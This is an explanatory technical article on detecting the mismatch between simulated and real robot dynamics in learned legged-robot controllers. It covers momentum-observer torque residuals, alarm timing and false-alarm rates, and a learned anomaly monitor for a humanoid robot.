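# Detecting the simulation-to-reality gap in deployed robot control policies

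## What is the simulation-to-reality gap, and what counts as detecting it?

The simulation-to-reality gap, or reality gap, is the difference between a robot in a physics simulator and the same robot in the world. It matters because many robot controllers are now developed entirely in simulation, where thousands of copies of a robot can run in parallel, faster than real time, and no hardware is damaged when one falls over. The controller then runs on a real robot whose motors, feet and sensors never quite match the simulated ones. It often works anyway, but when it doesn't, the robot may still walk normally for a while before it falls. The practical question is whether anything on board could have detected the difference before the fall.

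### From observation to torque

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes in an observation and outputs an action. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) describes a simple example, a 270 g four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The observation is a list of 86 numbers covering the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the joint angles, a reference posture, the speed and turn rate requested by the user, and the policy's own previous action. The policy uses no camera. Apart from the commands and the previous action, it relies on proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body. The action is eight numbers, one position offset per joint. The policy runs at 50 Hz, producing a new action every 20 milliseconds, and computing each one takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

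Those eight numbers are angles, and a motor needs something closer to a torque. A second and much simpler controller, usually inside the motor unit, makes the conversion. The standard rule is proportional-derivative (PD) control:

τ = Kp (q_des − q) − Kd q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle, q_des the target angle, q̇ the joint's velocity and τ the torque. Kp acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd like the strength of a damper that slows it down. In the motor model that Flores Alvarez and colleagues fitted, Kp is about 0.6 newton metres per radian and the torque cannot exceed 0.228 newton metres, so a joint at rest reaches the limit when its target is about 0.38 radians (22 degrees) away. Larger systems add more control loops above this one. In *SLIM*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put an arm on a commercial four-legged robot and ran a vision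 policy at 10 Hz, a leg policy at 50 Hz and the motor drivers at roughly 500 Hz.

The inner loop makes a mismatch hard to detect from joint angles alone. If a leg is heavier than the simulated one, the joint sags a little further from its target, which increases the term (q_des − q) and therefore the torque, so the leg still ends up near its target. This is one reason some methods use residuals, the torque that a physical model cannot account for.

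### Two pairs of functions

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the usual formal picture. Let s be the full state of the robot and its surroundings, a the action and z the observation. A simulator then consists of a transition function T_sim(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′, and an observation function O_sim(z | s), which gives what the sensors report in a given state. The real robot has its own pair, T_real and O_real. With D standing for any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the two gaps are

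G_dyn = average of D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) over the states and actions of the real robot

G_sense = average of D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) over the states of the real robot

G_dyn is the dynamics gap and G_sense is the sensing gap, which the survey calls the perception gap. Both are averaged over what the real robot does, so poor simulation of ice adds nothing to the gap for a robot that never leaves a dry warehouse. Detection has to be indirect because T_real is unknown, the true state s is hidden, and the running robot gets only one measurement z per time step. A monitor can only compare z with an expected measurement, and a surprising z may come from either the dynamics or the sensing function.

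Actuators are a large source of dynamics error. According to a survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model motors as delivering torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag, have dead zones near zero and lose motion in the play between gear teeth. Motor electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. Battery voltage can drop under load, which lowers the maximum torque just when a fast movement needs it. Every command passes through the motors, so actuator errors affect the transition function and belong with the dynamics, although the survey lists actuation separately.

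Contact is the other large source of the gap. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, points to rigid bodies with simplified surface meshes, and to material properties such as stiffness and friction that simulators leave out or approximate to save computing time. Heat, wear and unmodelled payloads also contribute, with wear changing stiffness and play over months.

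On the sensing side, real cameras capture lighting and lens effects that the renderer lacked. Depth sensors leave structured holes at the edges of objects, and these carry over into terrain maps built from their readings. Readings from inertial units drift. Many simulators add plain Gaussian noise of fixed size, while real sensor noise depends on motion and temperature and is correlated from one reading to the next. Sensing and dynamics gaps can also produce different symptoms. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, associates a dynamics gap with overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping, and a sensing gap with a correct plan carried out in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

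These causes change at different rates. An object's mass stays constant through a task, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly as it warms up and wears. A monitor tuned to sudden changes can miss this drift.

A large reality gap does not necessarily cause a large loss of performance. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's expected score in simulation and its score on the robot. Only the performance gap has to be small for a transfer to succeed. Aoshima and Servin (2024), in *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain*, moved a digging controller from a fast simulator to a much finer one. The two simulators differed by about 15%, and the controller lost about 5% of its performance. This shows that the two gaps can differ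 in size, but because both environments were simulated, it is little evidence of how much they would differ on a real machine.

### Domain randomization

The most common way to keep the performance gap small is domain randomization. Engineers vary the simulator's parameters during training, such as masses, friction, delays and sensor noise, and search for the policy with the best average score over the range. Because the policy does not receive these values as input, it has to perform tolerably well under all of them. Engineers hope the real robot's parameters fall within the range.

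Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained a robot with its foot shape varied randomly among a sphere and three short cylinders. On hardware they then fitted hexagonal, square and spiked feet that the training had never included, and the robot walked on all four test surfaces with every one of them. Walking is a lenient criterion, though, because the robot could meet it with a speed error almost as large as its commanded speed of 0.15 metres per second. The typical error was between 0.041 and 0.065 metres per second with rounded feet and reached 0.136 with spikes on artificial turf. They also had no hardware comparison with a policy trained on one foot shape, so the result does not show how much the randomization contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison for a different set of variations. Training without random disturbances to the arm's control, its mounting and the objects reduced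 success on the full task from 78% to 43%, though the second figure varied widely between their three training runs.

Randomization makes detection less urgent, because fewer mismatches end in failure, but it also makes detection harder. A mismatch changes the robot's outward behaviour less, and a monitor that learns what is normal from the same randomized simulator will accept a wider range of conditions. For example, if training covers payloads from 0 to 5 kg and the deployed robot is supposed to carry nothing, the monitor will treat a forgotten 4 kg load as normal, even though it uses up most of the margin. Widening the range further does not keep improving the policy either; *Physical AI* warns that very broad ranges produce cautious policies without curing the failures that occur in deployment.

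### Measuring the gap off the job

Before deployment there is a more direct way to see the dynamics gap. Engineers record the commands that a real robot executed together with the motion that followed, feed the same commands to the simulator, and compare. This is open-loop replay. With the policy switched on in both places, any small difference would change the next observation, hence the next command, and soon the two runs would be answering different questions. Fixed commands prevent that. The usual score, which Aljalbout and colleagues call offline replay error, is the squared distance between simulated and real state, averaged over the recording:

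E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

Such a comparison exposed a large error in the simulation of the 270 g quadruped. Flores Alvarez and colleagues mounted a single leg on a test fixture with its foot free in the air, drove each joint with sudden steps and a slow sinusoidal sweep, and simulated the same commands. With the manufacturer's nominal gains and no allowance for friction or the inertia of the motor's rotor, the simulated joint angle had a root-mean-square error of about 0.49 radians (28 degrees). A numerical search then adjusted stiffness, damping, rotor inertia and friction to minimize the difference between the simulated and measured trajectories. The error dropped to 0.029 radians at the hip and 0.025 at the knee, and to 0.019 on another motor of the same model that was not used in the fit.

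The improvement of 17 to 20 times somewhat overstates the method's benefit because the initial model was crude. The final error of one or two degrees is more informative, but it was measured on a leg that touched nothing, so the test left out ground contact, where much of the dynamics gap lies. One spare motor is also weak evidence about variation between units, which the paper lists as uncharacterised.

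A good fit does not guarantee true parameters either. Once the torque hits its limit, a stiffer joint with a heavier rotor can move almost exactly like a softer one with a lighter rotor, and Flores Alvarez and colleagues had to hold the stiffness near its nominal value to get a definite answer. *Physical AI* states more generally that different combinations of motor strength, payload and gain can produce nearly identical motion, and that slow movements in free space reveal little about how quickly a motor responds. The same ambiguity makes it hard to identify the cause of a mismatch while the robot is working.

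How to interpret the error over time is a separate problem. Aoshima and Servin compared simulations with a real 15-tonne wheel loader filling its bucket from a gravel pile and found a gap of around 10% across motion, forces, loaded mass and work. They note that an instantaneous error measure registers a delay as error throughout the run, even if two machines follow the same path and one just starts slightly late. Contact makes this worse because a tiny difference can lead to another path that is just as physically plausible. They recommend looking at how fast two trajectories separate at the beginning and giving less weight to the size of the error later on. Their recommendation is for checking a coarse simulation against the finest run of the same simulator, but the reasoning also applies to hardware. It also explains why many online monitors predict only one step ahead and start each prediction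 from the latest measurement. This keeps old errors from accumulating, so the remaining error is close to the rate of separation.

Aoshima and Servin argue that there is no objective measure of the simulation-to-reality gap, because it depends on the task. They count a gap as small when it is less than the variation between instances of the real system. Someone must therefore choose a monitor's alarm threshold, usually based on the spread of prediction errors in runs that a person has judged normal.

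### Tolerating, adapting and detecting

A robot control system can tolerate, adapt to, or detect a mismatch between simulation and reality, such as an unexpected 3 kg bag on a walking robot's back. A policy trained with randomized payloads may tolerate the bag and keep walking, slightly lower and slower, although nothing in the system represents the bag. An adaptive policy infers something about its current conditions from recent observations and actions, and adapts by pushing harder with the robot's legs. The inferred quantity is usually a short vector of unlabelled numbers inside the network, which has no threshold attached and which nobody reads. A monitor that compares expected with measured motion may detect the mismatch and raise an alarm within a second, but the robot can still fall over unless another program acts on the alarm.

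The literature often does not distinguish detecting the gap from adapting to it. Aljalbout and colleagues, for example, describe one family of methods as making a policy capable of "detecting and reacting to" physical parameters, but this detection happens inside the policy and produces no warning. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a stricter sense. Its monitor runs beside an unchanged humanoid policy at 50 Hz and checks for any mismatch that remains after randomization and simulator calibration.

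What a monitor detects depends on how its alarm threshold is set. If the threshold comes from simulated runs, the persistent difference between simulator and robot shows up immediately as a deviation, which is useful to an engineer debugging a first transfer. If it comes from a few minutes of good behaviour on the real robot, the monitor treats that difference as normal and raises an alarm only for new problems, as an operator would want.

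A controller that tolerates a mismatch between simulation and reality can make it harder to detect. Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, observe that a controller masks faults by suppressing disturbances. The better the controller compensates for a mismatch, the later the evidence appears, and some mismatches cause no visible error until conditions change.

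### Scoring an alarm

In a hypothetical run, a two-legged robot walks normally until a knee motor loses part of its strength at 10.0 seconds. The controller compensates, the prediction error rises gradually, the monitor raises an alarm at 10.6 seconds, and the robot hits the floor at 11.5 seconds. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) provides two measures of the alarm's timing. Response time runs from the start of the fault to the alarm, here 0.6 seconds. Lead time runs from the alarm to the failure, here 0.9 seconds. For a given fall, the two add up to a fixed total, here 1.5 seconds, so any extra time spent confirming the fault reduces the time left to act on it by the same amount.

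Two further measures need many runs. The true positive rate is the share of faulty runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. The episode-level false alarm rate is the share of normal runs in which it raises at least one. Moving the threshold changes everything at once, as in these equally invented figures for the same fall:

| Threshold | Alarm at | Response time | Lead time | Normal runs with a false alarm |
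|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s | 12 in 100 |
| Middle | 10.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 2 in 100 |
| High | 11.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.1 s | 0 in 100 |

All three settings catch the fault, so this run adds the same amount to the true positive rate each time. But Prabhakaran and colleagues want at least 0.2 seconds of lead time for Digit, a 1.6-metre two-legged robot, and the high threshold gives less than that. A true positive rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a warning came early enough to be useful. Response time is also limited, because it has to be measured from the moment the fault began. If a friction value has been wrong since the first step, the only such moment is the start of the run.

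False alarms are counted per run rather than per time step because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a run. At 50 Hz, a ten-minute walk contains 30,000 decisions. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 95% of ten-minute walks would contain at least one. Munn and colleagues therefore report their simulated true positive rate at an episode-level false alarm rate of 0.5%. They can use a rate this low in simulation because normal runs are easy to produce there. On the real robot they had only 15 normal runs, so the smallest observable rate above zero was one in 15, or about 7%.

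Studies also differ in what the monitor is supposed to catch. Munn and colleagues count a run as faulty if they introduced an abnormal condition such as a push, an extra load or a delay, whether or not the robot fell. Prabhakaran and colleagues want an alarm only for faults that end in a fall. If a robot is pushed but stays upright, an alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second, so rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

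## What do torque and momentum residuals reveal about the real dynamics?

The inner control loop compensates for an unexpected load, so the load has little effect on the joint angles but still shows in the torque. To compute a residual, an onboard program needs a physical model of the robot that predicts how much torque each movement should take.

### From the equation of motion to a residual

For an arm with its base bolted to the floor, Newton's laws give one torque balance per joint. Together the balances read

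M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ + r

Here q, q̇ and q̈ are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations. M is the inertia matrix, which relates accelerations to the torques they need in the current posture. C q̇ collects the centrifugal and Coriolis torques that arise when joints move together, g is the torque needed to hold the links up against gravity, and τ is the motor torque. Everything missing from the model goes into r:

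r = M q̈ + C q̇ + g − τ

The residual r is zero when the model is exact and nothing is touching the robot. A load missing from the model, a stiff bearing or a hand pushing on the arm makes it non-zero.

What the residual can detect depends on which torque is used for τ. De Luca's university lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuator faults*, use the commanded torque because the torque a faulty motor delivers is unknown. If a motor produces only 80% of its commanded torque, the missing 20% appears in the residual. To find where something touches a leg, Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, instead measure torque with strain gauges at the joint outputs, which keeps gearbox friction out of the calculation. But a residual based on measured torque should stay near zero when a motor weakens, because the sensor measures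 the reduced torque and the balance still holds. The commanded torque is therefore more useful for detecting weak motors, although the residual then also contains friction.

The acceleration q̈ in the formula is hard to calculate accurately. Joint encoders measure angles, so a program has to differentiate twice to get accelerations, which amplifies small errors. If one velocity reading is wrong by 0.05 radians per second on a robot that takes 1,000 readings per second, the acceleration is wrong by 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 radians per second squared. For a joint with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m², the residual is then wrong by 10 N·m. Smoothing the acceleration reduces the error but delays the signal.

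Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried the direct calculation on a DeepRobotics Lite3, a four-legged robot of about 11.6 kg. They trained a policy that used a disturbance estimate computed from reconstructed accelerations, but the physical robot quickly lost stability and fell. Their system also subtracted the estimate from the motor torques, so noise in the estimate shook the robot. A monitor that only reads the same noisy signal would raise false alarms but wouldn't make the robot fall.

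### The momentum observer

The usual way around the acceleration is to work with the robot's generalized momentum, p = M(q) q̇, which needs only angles and velocities. By the product rule its rate of change is M q̈ + Ṁ q̇. The torque balance supplies M q̈, and a standard property of robot models, Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, simplifies the rest:

ṗ = τ + Cᵀ q̇ − g + r

Apart from r, a program can compute every term on the right from measured angles, measured velocities and the motor torque. It can therefore predict how the momentum should change, compare the prediction with M q̇, and attribute the difference to r. The momentum observer does this continuously:

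r̂(t) = L [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + Cᵀ q̇ − g + r̂) ds ]

where r̂ is the estimated residual, L is a positive gain and the integral runs from the start to the present. At each time step the program computes the current momentum, adds the latest predicted change to a running total, subtracts that total and the starting momentum from the current momentum, and multiplies the result by L. The running total includes r̂ itself. Without it, a constant load would make the difference grow forever. With it, differentiating both sides gives

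dr̂/dt = L (r − r̂)

The estimate approaches the true residual at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, like a low-pass filter with a time constant of 1/L. The program never computes an acceleration or inverts the inertia matrix.

Now suppose an arm holds still and someone hangs an unexpected 1 kg weight 0.4 m from a joint, measured horizontally. Gravity adds 1 × 9.81 × 0.4, or about 3.9 N·m. If the alarm threshold is 2 N·m, the estimate grows as 3.9 (1 − e^(−Lt)) and crosses the threshold at

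t = −ln(1 − 2/3.92) / L ≈ 0.71 / L

A gain of 2 per second gives 0.36 seconds, and a gain of 25 gives 0.03 seconds. The higher gain also makes the estimate noisier. The program multiplies momentum by L, so a velocity error δ immediately changes the estimate by L × M × δ. A high gain also lets through more of the rapid load changes that are normal in walking. The table uses the earlier joint, with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m² and a velocity error of 0.05 radians per second, and assumes the observer updates often enough to behave like the continuous formula.

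| Gain L (per second) | Time to cross 2 N·m | Error from the velocity reading | Share of a twice-per-second load swing that reaches the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 s | 0.01 N·m | 8% |
| 2 | 0.36 s | 0.02 N·m | 16% |
| 25 | 0.03 s | 0.25 N·m | 89% |
| 250 | 0.003 s | 2.5 N·m | 100% |

At a gain of 250, a single bad reading exceeds the threshold. A gain of 25 would be fine for the arm in the example, but on a walking robot it would let most of the rhythm of the footfalls into the estimate. Raising the gain also cannot make up for a threshold that is too high. A 0.5 kg weight in the same place produces 1.96 N·m and never triggers this alarm at any gain. A 1 kg weight hanging directly below the joint doesn't trigger it either, because its lever arm is zero. Whether a load triggers the alarm therefore depends partly on the robot's posture.

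### From faulty motors to collisions

De Luca and Mattone (2003), in *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta*, introduced the momentum residual to detect actuator failures in robot arms, including simultaneous failures at two joints, and tested it numerically on a two-link arm. De Luca and Mattone (2005), in *Sensorless robot collision detection and hybrid force/motion control*, noticed that a collision affects the equations much as a faulty motor does, because both add a torque that nobody commanded. They reused the residual to detect contact without touch sensors, again in simulation on a two-link arm.

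On a fixed arm, the pattern of residuals across joints also shows where the contact is. A push on the third link loads joints one to three but not the joints further out, because the force travels through the first three to the base. Grinberg and Ding therefore identify the contacted link from the outermost joint whose residual exceeds the threshold. This rule can fail in some postures, since a force parallel to a joint's axis produces no torque about that joint.

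van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues (2022), in *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator*, tested the idea on hardware with ANYmal, a four-legged robot carrying a six-joint arm. They first compared ways of estimating the external torque in 40 collisions with the arm. Direct calculation from accelerations gave a force noise of 0.72 N and a detection delay of 179 milliseconds. A basic momentum observer gave 0.30 N and 159 milliseconds. The direct calculation was slower because its noisy accelerations needed heavy filtering. More elaborate observers reduced the noise or the force error further, but they were slower to respond and harder to tune.

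In their main experiment, van Dam and colleagues applied 416 collisions with a hand-held force sensor, at forces from 5 to 165 N, and detected 99% of them with 98% precision. These rates are weak evidence of how well the method works during walking, because only 12 of the collisions happened while the robot was trotting, and all the misses were among those 12. The 99% rate implies three to six misses, so the method missed a quarter to a half of the collisions during trotting. Some of the missed pushes were weaker than 10 N, while the noise in the raw estimate reached 35 N as the feet hit the ground. They also needed separate thresholds for standing, moving the arm and trotting.

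Van Dam and colleagues' treatment of slow errors matters even more for detecting a simulation-to-reality mismatch. Unmodelled loads and model errors shifted the estimated arm force by a steady amount, about 7 N. To prevent false alarms, they used a band-pass filter that kept only changes between 0.4 and 3 Hz. This works well for collisions and lets the detector ignore a 2 kg load on the robot's back, but a monitor meant to detect a wrong payload or a badly modelled joint needs the slow part that the filter removes. The system computes that part separately, as a running average of the force between collisions. It freezes the average during a collision and subtracts it to estimate how hard the robot was hit. The average is already an estimate of the mismatch, although they use it only as a correction.

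### A residual for a walking robot

A walking robot is harder to model because its base is free to move. The trunk has six degrees of freedom that no motor drives directly, and the full momentum calculation requires the trunk's velocity through space, which ordinary onboard sensors do not measure directly. The ground also pushes on the feet at every step, so the external torque is large even when nothing is wrong.

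Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, get around the missing velocity by treating the trunk as if it were bolted in place. Only the model makes this assumption, and the real robot moves freely. The observer then needs just the joint angles, joint velocities and commanded torques. In their notation the residual is the sum of four parts:

r = J_cᵀ f_c + τ_ext + Δ_fb + δ_τ

J_cᵀ f_c is the effect of the ground forces f_c on the leg joints, where the contact Jacobian J_c is the matrix that relates forces at the feet to torques at the joints. τ_ext is any other outside torque on the joints, such as from an object pushing a leg. Δ_fb is the error from treating the trunk as fixed, and δ_τ is the difference between the torque a motor delivers and the torque commanded by the controller. The observer estimates only the sum of these terms.

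A bag on the robot's back changes this sum even though it applies no torque directly to the leg joints. The feet have to push harder against the ground, which changes J_cᵀ f_c, and the trunk accelerates differently, which changes Δ_fb. Yang and colleagues feed the twelve estimated residuals, one per joint, to the policy as extra inputs. They use a gain of 2 per second and a time step of 0.02 seconds, so the estimate reaches 63% of a sudden constant change after about half a second.

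Yang and colleagues tested how the residuals respond to added load by simulating 100 Lite3 robots walking at 0.8 metres per second. Three seconds in, the torso mass jumped from 5.6 to 11.2 kg, an increase almost twice the largest load used in training (3 kg). The knee residuals became more variable and rose on all four legs, with the largest lasting changes on the rear legs. Residuals at other joints changed by different amounts. This pattern is more informative than a single load warning would be, because a load further forward would presumably shift more of the change to the front legs. However, Yang and colleagues didn't vary the load's position in this test, so they do not show that the pattern reliably identifies it.

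The residuals were also well away from zero before the load was applied. This is expected, because they include both normal ground forces and the error of the fixed-base model. A threshold measured from zero would therefore trigger false alarms during ordinary walking.

The extra inputs made the policy more robust to heavy loads. Yang and colleagues compared four policies at five torso masses, from 5.6 kg to three times that, on five kinds of simulated terrain. A run succeeded if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. The policies included a standard one with no adaptation, a version of rapid motor adaptation (in which a network infers a latent environment code from recent motion), and RL2AC, which adds adaptive torque corrections to a learned policy.

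| Policy | Success at 2.5 times torso mass | Success at 3 times torso mass | Success on rough slopes, all masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARO | 87.4% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 84.6% | 36.4% | 74.0% |
| RL2AC | 44.9% | 0.2% | 34.7% |
| Standard policy | 1.0% | 0.0% | 36.4% |

CARO's advantage over rapid motor adaptation is large only at the heaviest load, and it does worse on rough slopes. Each cell averages thousands of simulated runs, but all runs of a method use one trained network, so another training run could easily change a gap as small as the 2.8 points at 2.5 times the mass. The 28-point gap at three times the mass is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's text gives CARO an average success rate of 88.6%, but its results by terrain average 87.1%.

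On the physical Lite3, Yang and colleagues compared CARO only with the standard policy. With 2.5 kg strapped to one side, CARO kept its heading in three trials, while the standard policy leaned towards the load and veered off course. CARO landed safely from a 0.2 metre platform in all three attempts, and the standard policy fell each time. When the payload was raised in steps of 0.5 kg, the standard policy failed at 6.5 kg, while CARO walked with 8.5 kg. The trials are few, but the differences are clear and support the claim that the residual helps the robot cope. They are weaker evidence about detection, because the published residual traces come from simulation, where the observer's model of the robot's links closely matches the simulated robot.

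Yang and colleagues name several limitations. Their bound covers the error of the estimate but does not prove that the robot stays stable. A higher gain amplifies measurement noise, and the combined residual cannot identify a force, its location or a physical parameter. During very dynamic movements, the error from the fixed-base assumption may dominate the signal. The bound is also loose for a walking robot. With their settings, it allows an error of up to 24 times the largest change in the residual between two consecutive time steps, and footfalls change the residual abruptly.

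### Taking the ground forces out

PACE, from an overlapping group at Beihang University, handles ground contact differently. Han and colleagues subtract the ground forces explicitly and call what remains the disturbance τ_d:

M q̈ + C q̇ + g − Jᵀ F_c = τ + τ_d

The Lite3 has no usable foot-force sensors, so a program estimates the forces F_c from joint and inertial measurements. For each leg, it computes the torques the leg would need if its foot touched nothing, subtracts them from the measured motor torques, and converts the difference into a force at the foot. It then discards physically impossible results, such as the ground pulling a foot downwards. In simulation, the estimated vertical forces had a typical error of 2.7 N, and using the estimates instead of the simulator's exact forces changed the disturbance by only about 0.05 N·m per joint. The leg model was close to correct in simulation,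 so the errors on hardware may well be larger.

Han and colleagues prove that if a disturbance never changes faster than d, the long-run estimation error is at most d/L. They set L to 1 per second, so if a bearing stiffens by 0.1 N·m per second, the estimate eventually lags by at most 0.1 N·m. For a constant load, the error shrinks to zero. The proof requires slow changes, which is the main reason for removing the ground forces first.

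Han and colleagues list payloads among the causes of τ_d, but the equations in CARO show that a load on the trunk reaches the leg joints mainly through higher forces at the feet. Once the program subtracts those forces, most of a steady load should appear in the foot-force estimates instead of τ_d. Over a full stride at steady speed, the average total vertical force on the feet equals the robot's weight, so an 11.5 kg load adds about 113 N. A monitor built on PACE would therefore have to track the foot forces as well as the disturbance.

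PACE uses the estimate twice, as an input to the policy and as a direct correction to the motors:

τ = Kp (q_des − q) − Kd q̇ − τ̂_d

The first two terms are standard proportional-derivative control, and the last cancels the estimated disturbance. On hardware, a comparison policy with a latent environment code carried 7.5 kg and failed at 8 kg. The motor correction alone raised the limit to 11 kg. The full system, which also gives the policy the disturbance estimate, carried 11.5 kg, nearly the robot's own mass, although training had included at most 3 kg. It also descended a 16 cm step in all five trials, whereas the comparison policy failed every trial on steps of 10 cm or higher. On large rocks, the full system succeeded in three of five trials and the motor correction alone in four of five, so giving the policy the estimate did not help in every test.

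An observer with a gain of 1 is slow for an alarm, because it reaches only 38% of a constant disturbance in 0.48 seconds. When Han and colleagues pushed the simulated robot sideways with 80 N for that long, it recovered 72 milliseconds after the push ended, while the comparison policy took 204 milliseconds. They attribute the quick recovery to the policy and the correction working together, so a good recovery time is not evidence that the observer itself responds quickly.

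### What an alarm would need

Neither CARO nor PACE tests an alarm threshold or reports an alarm time or false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues write that CARO can "detect and respond to" a sudden change, but their evidence is the robot's performance and residual curves averaged over many runs. A working monitor would have to decide from a single noisy recording.

To turn such a signal into an alarm, engineers would first have to measure its normal values on the real robot. These depend on the gait, the speed and the phase of the stride. One simple approach is to record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the residuals at each phase over many normal strides, and then to monitor

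s = (r̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r̂ − μ)

This number measures how unusual the current residuals are relative to their normal spread, accounting for joints that tend to vary together. It would also detect an unusual combination, such as high rear-knee residuals with normal front ones, even if no joint exceeded its usual range.

The alarm also needs a rule for ignoring brief spikes. In an experiment on a small two-link machine, De Luca required the residual to stay above its threshold for 0.02 seconds before declaring a fault, and below it for 0.03 seconds before clearing the alarm. On a trotting robot, each footfall can disturb the residual for longer than 0.02 seconds, so the wait before declaring a fault would probably have to cover at least one stride. That wait, plus the delay of a slow observer, could use up most of the time between a fault and a fall.

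Even a reliable alarm would not identify the cause. In *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the force at the hand of a robot with wheeled legs and an arm, but their momentum observer's output also included ground forces and model errors. To separate out the hand force, they added contact constraints, such as the rule that the ground can push but not pull, and a neural network to correct the remaining error. They do not claim that this separation is unique, because different combinations of forces can produce the same joint torques. A sensor fault can also be mistaken for a load.

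The size of the residual also doesn't show how close the robot is to falling. CARO walked with 8.5 kg on its back, so an alarm at 4 kg would correctly detect the mismatch but would be a false warning of a fall. Setting a useful threshold for falls would require tests that record the residual while raising the load until the robot fails. Both groups ran such tests on hardware but published the payload limits without the matching residuals.

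### Faults that compensation hides

The direct correction in PACE can make a growing fault harder to detect for any monitor that measures how well the robot follows its commands. In a hypothetical example, a joint has a stiffness Kp of 40 N·m per radian, and a failing bearing adds 0.5 N·m of resistance every second. After 16 seconds the extra torque is 8 N·m. Without compensation, the joint would lag its target by an additional 8/40 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, which is easy to notice. With compensation and a gain of 1, the estimate trails the fault by 0.5 N·m, so the additional lag is 0.5/40 = 0.0125 radians, or 0.7 degrees. The additional lag stays at 0.7 degrees however large the fault becomes, as long as the fault grows at the same rate and the motor has torque to spare.

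The estimate keeps rising and reaches 7.5 N·m after 16 seconds. Compensation doesn't erase it, because the observer's formula uses the full commanded torque, including the correction. When the motor pushes harder to cancel the resistance, the model predicts faster movement. The joint does not speed up, so the difference remains in the residual.

De Luca shows the same effect on real hardware with an ordinary controller. A standard feedback loop held a joint at 30 degrees while the experimenters removed 10% of the motor's power for a fraction of a second. The slides describe the faults as "unobservable" in the joint positions, but the filtered residual revealed them. A learned policy can also hide a change, even without a direct correction to the motors. When the torso mass doubled in the CARO simulations, the average speed error rose only from about 0.08 to 0.09 metres per second, while the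 knee residuals shifted clearly. The standard policy's speed error rose more, from about 0.075 to 0.125, so a monitor based on speed would have been more likely to detect the change under that policy.

Compensation works only while the motor has torque left. If the joint in the example needs 12 N·m for normal walking and its motor can deliver 20, the resistance uses up the 8 N·m reserve after 16 seconds. The joint then falls behind quickly, and a tracking error that had looked harmless becomes large. Comparing the estimated disturbance with the remaining torque would give an earlier warning. An estimate of 5 N·m, reached about 11 seconds after the fault began, would mean that more than half of the reserve was gone and that the motor would reach its limit in roughly 5 seconds.

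## Can a monitor trained in simulation recognise abnormal behaviour on a real robot?

A monitor can learn normal behaviour from recordings instead of relying on a physical model, as a residual does. Recording a real robot for hours is slow, and a person has to confirm that nothing was wrong at the time, whereas a simulator can produce hours of fault-free walking with little effort. However, a monitor trained in simulation may raise alarms on a healthy robot just because real walking differs from simulated walking.

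Munn and colleagues tested the idea with RAPT, their monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. The July 2026 version of their paper reports 78 hardware test runs, up from 27 in the first version.

### Scoring each measurement

They first ran finished policies in a simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, and recorded the robot's proprioception 50 times a second. For walking, each time step contains 96 numbers, or channels. The data set they released, *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, holds 6.2 hours of simulated walking for training (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). They rescaled every channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which puts joint angles and turning rates on a common scale.

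A neural network then learns to describe normal measurements. Its core is a gated recurrent unit, a small network that carries a memory from one time step to the next, so the output depends on recent history. The network passes this information through a narrow layer and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every channel. The narrow layer and noise in the training inputs help keep the network from copying its input.

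Training makes the recorded measurements as probable as possible under the predicted Gaussian distributions. It does so by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one channel with measured value x is

ℓ = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ + ½ ln(2π)

The first term grows with the square of the error, measured in units of the predicted spread. The term ln σ stops the network from making every error look small by always predicting a huge spread. After training, the same formula scores each new measurement, and a high score means an improbable one. In the following invented example, two channels have the same error but very different scores:

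| Channel | Predicted spread σ | Score with no error | Score with an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist angle, normally steady | 0.1 | −1.38 | 11.12 |
| Ankle velocity, normally jumpy | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

An error of 0.5 is five times the usual spread at the wrist but well within the usual spread at the ankle. The network can also change its predicted spread, σ, from moment to moment, for example by raising it when a foot lands. A fixed limit on the size of the error would have to allow for the largest normal errors at the ankle, so it would miss an error of 0.5 at the wrist.

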